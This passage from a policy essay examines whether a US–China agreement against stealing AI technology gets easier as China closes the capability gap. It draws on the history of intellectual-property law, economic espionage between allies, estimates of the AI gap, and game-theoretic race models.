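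Companies also complicate the bargain for the leader. Stafford and Trager assume that a state controls access to its companies' technology, for instance through export controls or informal pressure. Washington can forbid Anthropic or OpenAI to share a method with China. Making them hand one over would be harder, because the method belongs to the company, which may still be earning money from it and would expect compensation. China would have to restrain companies that want to copy. If its promise did not cover Chinese companies, American companies would have little reason to keep sharing their methods.

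## Do the positions reverse as capabilities converge?

As a trailing state catches up, its rival has fewer secrets worth stealing, and its own developers have more secrets to lose. At some point it should want the ban on theft that it once resisted, and the leading state should no longer have to offer something in return.

The payoff formula from the invented example gives a rough idea of when this happens. With the same patience and 50 percent chance of detection, a state needs no payment once it loses about 1.2 times as much to the other side's spies as it gains from its own. Its losses must exceed its gains because it also needs a reason not to cheat.

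### Imitators that became protectors

American publishers spent most of the nineteenth century reprinting British novels without paying for them. The first federal copyright law, passed in 1790, protected only citizens and residents, and Congress did not protect foreign authors until 1891. By then British publishers were copying American books too. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* had sold more than a million copies in Britain, most of them pirated. American authors also wanted the change because their books competed at home with British ones that publishers got for free.

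Switzerland had no lasting national patent law until 1888. Its watchmakers wanted one because foreign firms imitated their work, but its chemical companies did not, because they copied German dyes. The 1888 law suited both because it covered only inventions that a physical model could represent, which excluded chemical processes. Switzerland extended patents to those processes in 1907, after Germany threatened tariffs on Swiss dyes and the chemical companies in Basel began inventing their own.

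The Netherlands fits the pattern less well. It repealed its patent law in 1869, when free traders attacked patents as monopolies, and passed a new one only in 1910. It was already rich by 1869, so backwardness does not explain the repeal. But Philips did behave as the reversal thesis predicts. It started in 1891 by making light bulbs from other people's inventions and later became a heavy user of patents.

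China passed its first modern patent law in 1984. It extended the law to medicines and chemicals in the early 1990s, after the United States threatened tariffs, and tightened it again around the time it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. Some later changes look more like China's own choice. It opened specialist intellectual property courts in 2014, and in 2020 it raised the maximum damages for deliberate patent infringement to five times the loss. In 2019, for the first time, Chinese applicants filed more international patent applications than American applicants did.

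The Swiss and Chinese governments both had inventors to protect by the time they tightened their laws, but both were also under foreign pressure. The American case is better evidence that domestic interests can change a country's position, since nobody could force Congress to act in 1891.

### Why protection first falls and then rises

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries* (Chen and Puttitanun, 2005) argues that a developing country can have reasons to strengthen protection even without foreign pressure. The paper models a country with two industries. In one, a domestic company imitates a better foreign product. In the other, one domestic company copies another's invention. The government must set one level of protection for both industries.

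Strong intellectual property protection hurts a country in industries where its companies imitate a foreign company, because the foreign company faces a weaker competitor and charges more. It helps in industries where the country's own companies invent, because they invest more when their inventions are hard to copy. As the country's engineers improve, they get better at both imitating and inventing. If their imitation improves faster at first, the government prefers to weaken protection. Once they can invent well, the government prefers to strengthen it.

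The 2002 working paper by Chen and Puttitanun includes a numerical example in which the best level of protection is

β = (2/3)θ² − (1/3)θ + 2/3

where β runs from 0 (no protection) to 1 (perfect protection) and θ is the country's technological ability. Protection starts at 0.67, falls to 0.63 when θ is 0.25, and rises to 0.83 when θ is 0.8, the highest level the example allows. They chose the functions behind this formula to show that a U-shape is possible, which does not make it likely.

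They then looked for the U-shape in data on 64 developing countries. The data ran from 1975 to 1995 in the working paper and to 2000 in the published article. They measured protection with an index that scores each country's patent law from 0 to 5, and compared each country with itself over time. As income rose, protection first fell and then rose. In the working paper, it was lowest at about $2,010 of output per person, in 1995 dollars.

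The curve is shallow, however. The working paper's coefficients imply that a country that quadruples its income from the low point strengthens its patent law by only about 6 percent, other things being equal. Joining the WTO had no detectable effect, but the data end just as the WTO's intellectual property rules were coming into force, so this is weak evidence about foreign pressure.

Stronger protection was also associated with many more patent applications by domestic inventors. This result is hard to interpret in the working paper, because stronger protection gives people more reason to apply for patents on things they would have invented anyway. The published article used American patent records, which should reduce the problem.

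Later research supports the U-shape more than the explanation for it. *Innovation, Imitation and Intellectual Property Rights in Developing Countries* derives the same pattern from a model of a country that switches from imitation to innovation. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade* (Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar, 2022) uses data on 112 countries and finds that protection falls and then rises with the size of a country's market. But it also finds that stronger protection reduced innovation in developing countries. If that is right, governments that tightened their laws may have been responding to something other than the needs of their inventors.

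### Strict laws at home, spies abroad

The U-shape concerns domestic law. Chen and Puttitanun assume that a government cannot protect inventors in one industry while it tolerates copying in another, perhaps because people who get away with copying in the second industry will try it in the first. But an intelligence agency can steal from foreign companies while the courts at home punish anyone who steals from domestic ones.

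China seems to have strengthened protection of intellectual property at home while continuing to steal it abroad. By about 2010, it had passed the income at which protection starts to rise, and in 2014 it opened its intellectual property courts. Suspected Chinese hackers were still breaking into American companies at the time, so China's stricter laws did not reliably predict what its hackers would do.

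A state with better inventors of its own has more to lose to foreign spies, but that does not make it trust its rival to keep a promise.

Rich allies have spied on one another's companies as well. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later said publicly that it had targeted American technology companies. He explained that France and the United States were military allies but business competitors. In 1993 the American company Hughes Aircraft pulled out of the Paris Air Show after a leaked list named it as a target of French spies. In 1995 France accused several Americans of political and economic spying and asked them to leave.

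France kept up its economic spying on the United States even though it was not far behind in aerospace and had valuable technology of its own. Its case shows that advanced states do not give up such spying just because they have something to lose. It doesn't show that a mutual promise to refrain would have failed, because the two governments had never made one.

### How far behind is China?

The reversal thesis matters for a deal only if China is close to the United States or soon will be. Finke's assumption of a seven-month American lead matches the average that Epoch AI, a research organization, found for the years since 2023. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. The shortest delay was four months and the longest 14. The data end in December 2025.

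The gap has probably narrowed since then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous analyst, estimates that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index when Moonshot released it in July. The model was only about a month and a half behind on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents.

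Other recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is an imperfect substitute, although the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American:

- Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from September, puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete.
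- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Some analysts give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent. But Stanford University's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be combined into a trend.

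The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the smaller figures may understate the gap.

All these estimates measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's latest. A thief cares more about how long it would otherwise wait for a model as good as the leader's current best. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match it around March 2027, 11 months later. Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to take six to 12 months, according to China Books Review. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos in February, so a thief inside the company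 could have gained several more weeks.

China is probably three to six months behind on released models and further behind on unreleased ones. If AI resembles East German industry, stealing helps a follower most when the gap is close to this size. The gap could shrink for some time before China has less reason to steal.

### Is China guarding its own AI?

A government that is starting to worry about theft would be expected to restrict access to its technology. There are some signs of this in China. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, wrote in July that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. Some Chinese developers had already closed some models for commercial reasons. Alibaba released many of its Qwen3 models openly in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only through hosted access.

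The new policy had not stopped open releases by December, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is open-weight. MacCarthy also attributes the policy to a different fear, that the United States could use Chinese models to attack China's networks. If China closed a model for that reason, it would still have more to lose from theft.

China restricted exports of some AI methods as early as August 2020, when it added technology for recommending personalized content to its list of controlled exports. The US government was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and China may have wanted leverage over the sale as much as protection for the algorithm. But a Chinese company led the world in recommendation, and China protected that technology while its language models were well behind.

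Beijing has also worried about what its engineers might reveal. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The authorities feared that the travelers might disclose confidential information, and that the Americans might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip.

Chinese complaints of American theft are becoming more specific. In December 2024 China's national cybersecurity response center accused an American intelligence agency of hacking two Chinese organizations to steal trade secrets. One designed advanced materials and the other worked on smart energy and digital technology. In July 2026 the commerce ministry complained that American companies distill Chinese models, but it did not propose a rule against the practice.

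China is acting more like a state with secrets to protect than it did a few years ago, but it has several reasons for this, including censorship, fear of cyberattacks and bargaining with Washington. None of its known actions amounts to asking for a no-theft commitment, which would be much better evidence that its interests had reversed.

### Why a close race could make theft more tempting

Being level could also make each theft matter more. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states that compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has some level of capability and decides how much of it to spend on safety, which slows it down. If k₁ and k₂ are the levels of performance left over, state 1 wins with probability

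1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is near 0 the result is mostly luck, and when m is very large the better state almost always wins.

The formula doesn't include theft, but it can be used to estimate what a stolen advance would be worth. Suppose m is 6 and a theft adds 0.1 to the thief's performance. If the two states are level, the thief's chance of winning rises from 50 to 65 percent. If the thief is 0.5 behind, its chance rises only from 5 to 8 percent, so the same secret is worth about four times as much when the states are level. Whichever state steals, a secret is worth more in a close race.

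Higher stakes alone would not make a promise between equals fail, because each would also lose more to the other's spies. The promise is in more danger if one theft could decide the race permanently. Suppose the race has some chance of ending each year, after which the promise is worth nothing to either side. For the promise to hold, the two equal states in the invented example need to catch only 19 percent of thefts if the race never ends, but about 80 percent if it has a 25 percent chance of ending each year. If they catch 50 percent, the promise fails once the yearly chance that the race ends passes about 15 percent.

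Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly study safety. In the extreme case where the slightest advantage decides the race, and each state knows the other's capability, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by η (how much a state minds losing to its rival), up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, the leader accepts no risk of disaster at a lead of 0.9, a 50 percent risk at 0.45, and a 90 percent risk at 0.09.

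The numbers are too stark to be forecasts, but they show how knowing that a race is close can be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Sputnik. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite program as urgent. Afterward the United States hurried, failed in a test that December, and reached orbit in January. This is evidence that a visible rival makes a state speed up, but weaker evidence of how much safety the state will sacrifice.

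In this model, knowing each other's capabilities leads states to take more risks only when small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, this knowledge makes them safer, because some discover that they are too far apart to bother racing hard. A commitment that bans stealing technology but lets spies report on a rival's progress would therefore be most dangerous in a close, decisive race, which might also be when each government most wants the reports.

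Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, are more hopeful about some close races. In their model, states can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes the risk while it is still behind, and catching up makes it more careful. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous.

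The second case sounds more like China in 2026, but nobody has measured the two governments' hostility as the model defines it. The two models also make different assumptions about what a state can do with its knowledge, and together they don't clearly show whether convergence would make the AI race safer. A no-theft commitment probably depends more on how final each government expects the result of the race to be than on the exact size of the capability gap.

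### Leads in different fields

Each state could have something to protect long before the two are level overall. According to Caixin Global's summary of Stanford's AI Index, the United States leads in notable models, by 50 to 30, and in private investment, while China leads in scientific publications and robots.

A Chinese analysis, Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), finds a similar split among products. It rates Chinese developers as level or ahead in open models, small models that run on a home computer, and conversation in Chinese, and close behind in making short videos. It rates American developers as ahead in long programming tasks, using many software tools at once, and reliability for business customers. It predicts that China will take another one or two years to catch up on long programming tasks. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was also about as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing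 the code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up research.

Chinese companies' open models need no protection from theft, but their robots and video tools might. A commitment that covered robotics and manufacturing as well as language models would protect more Chinese companies, and some of them might lobby Beijing to sign it.

The Swiss patent law of 1888 shows the risk of this approach, because it protected the field in which Switzerland invented and exempted the one in which it copied. China could likewise accept a rule on robots and refuse one on model weights, while the United States would want the reverse. Each would have to accept the rule the other wanted, and they might disagree about whether the trade was fair. If general AI models can eventually design better robots, model weights are worth far more than robot technology.

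### If China pulled ahead

A full reversal would make the United States the trailing state. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* concludes that China could take at least a visible lead on a major ranking. scaling01 projects that, if the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch's.

The United States could make unusually good use of stolen models. It has more advanced chips than China, so it could run more copies of a stolen model, and its engineers would have little trouble learning from one. Obama said in 2015 that his government did not spy for commercial gain, but at the time American companies had little use for Chinese secrets. A president who believed that China was about to gain a decisive military advantage would probably target China's models for national security reasons, whether or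 not American companies would benefit.

China would then have the same reasons to want a no-theft commitment that Washington has now, but only if its developers stopped publishing their best models.

The prospect of leading could in principle persuade China to sign early, since the promise would later protect it. Suppose, as in the invented example, that the trailing state loses 8 a year from giving up mutual theft until it draws level, and gains 3 a year from then on. With the same patience, and ignoring the temptation to cheat, it does better by signing today than by never signing if it expects to draw level within about three years.

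But China would do better still by stealing until it drew level and signing then. The United States could threaten to withdraw the offer, but that threat would be hard to believe, because once the two were level, the United States would also gain from the promise. China might also worry that catching up would take longer without theft. Expecting to lead would therefore make China less hostile to a promise in the long run without giving it much reason to sign now.

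### Should the leader make a deal now or wait?

The leading state has the most to offer while it is well ahead. Free Chinese models are already reducing the value of hosted access. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. Chips are harder to copy, so they should keep their value longer. China Books Review says the United States has only a short time to shape the rules before China catches up, and recommends acting on the assumption that China will.

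The argument for waiting is that a trailing state that demands a lot today in return for a promise not to steal might ask for nothing once it has caught up. Stafford and Trager find that some pacts work only when the gap between the two sides is moderate, which suggests that the best time may be between now and parity, although their pact covers research rather than theft.

If the leader waits for parity, the theft continues in the meantime. In the invented example, the leader loses 14 a year to mutual theft, while the cheapest workable deal would cost it 10.2. Each year of waiting therefore leaves it 3.8 worse off than the deal would, so paying year by year is better than waiting, even if parity is close. The leader should avoid making a large payment up front for a promise that its rival would soon want anyway.

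The leader could offer compensation that shrinks as the gap closes, such as a yearly allowance of computing power that ends at parity. The two governments would have to agree on how to measure the gap. In July 2026, they could have chosen between estimates of a month and a half and five months for the same model. China would also have a reason to hide its best models, so that it looked further behind and kept the allowance.

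Finke describes a similar problem with agreements that relax their limits once AI is safer. A condition that is easy to verify tends to be a poor measure of what the parties care about, and anyone with a stake in the result will try to meet the condition without achieving its purpose. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies conditions under which it would end entirely. A fixed schedule with a date for renegotiation would be cruder but harder to manipulate.

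All of this assumes that the gap will close. If AI systems start to do most AI research, the leader could pull further ahead instead, and the trailing state would never come to want the rule for its own sake. An American government that expects this should not count on convergence to reduce what it must offer for the promise. It would have to decide now whether a promise is worth the concessions or whether to spend the money on security against theft.
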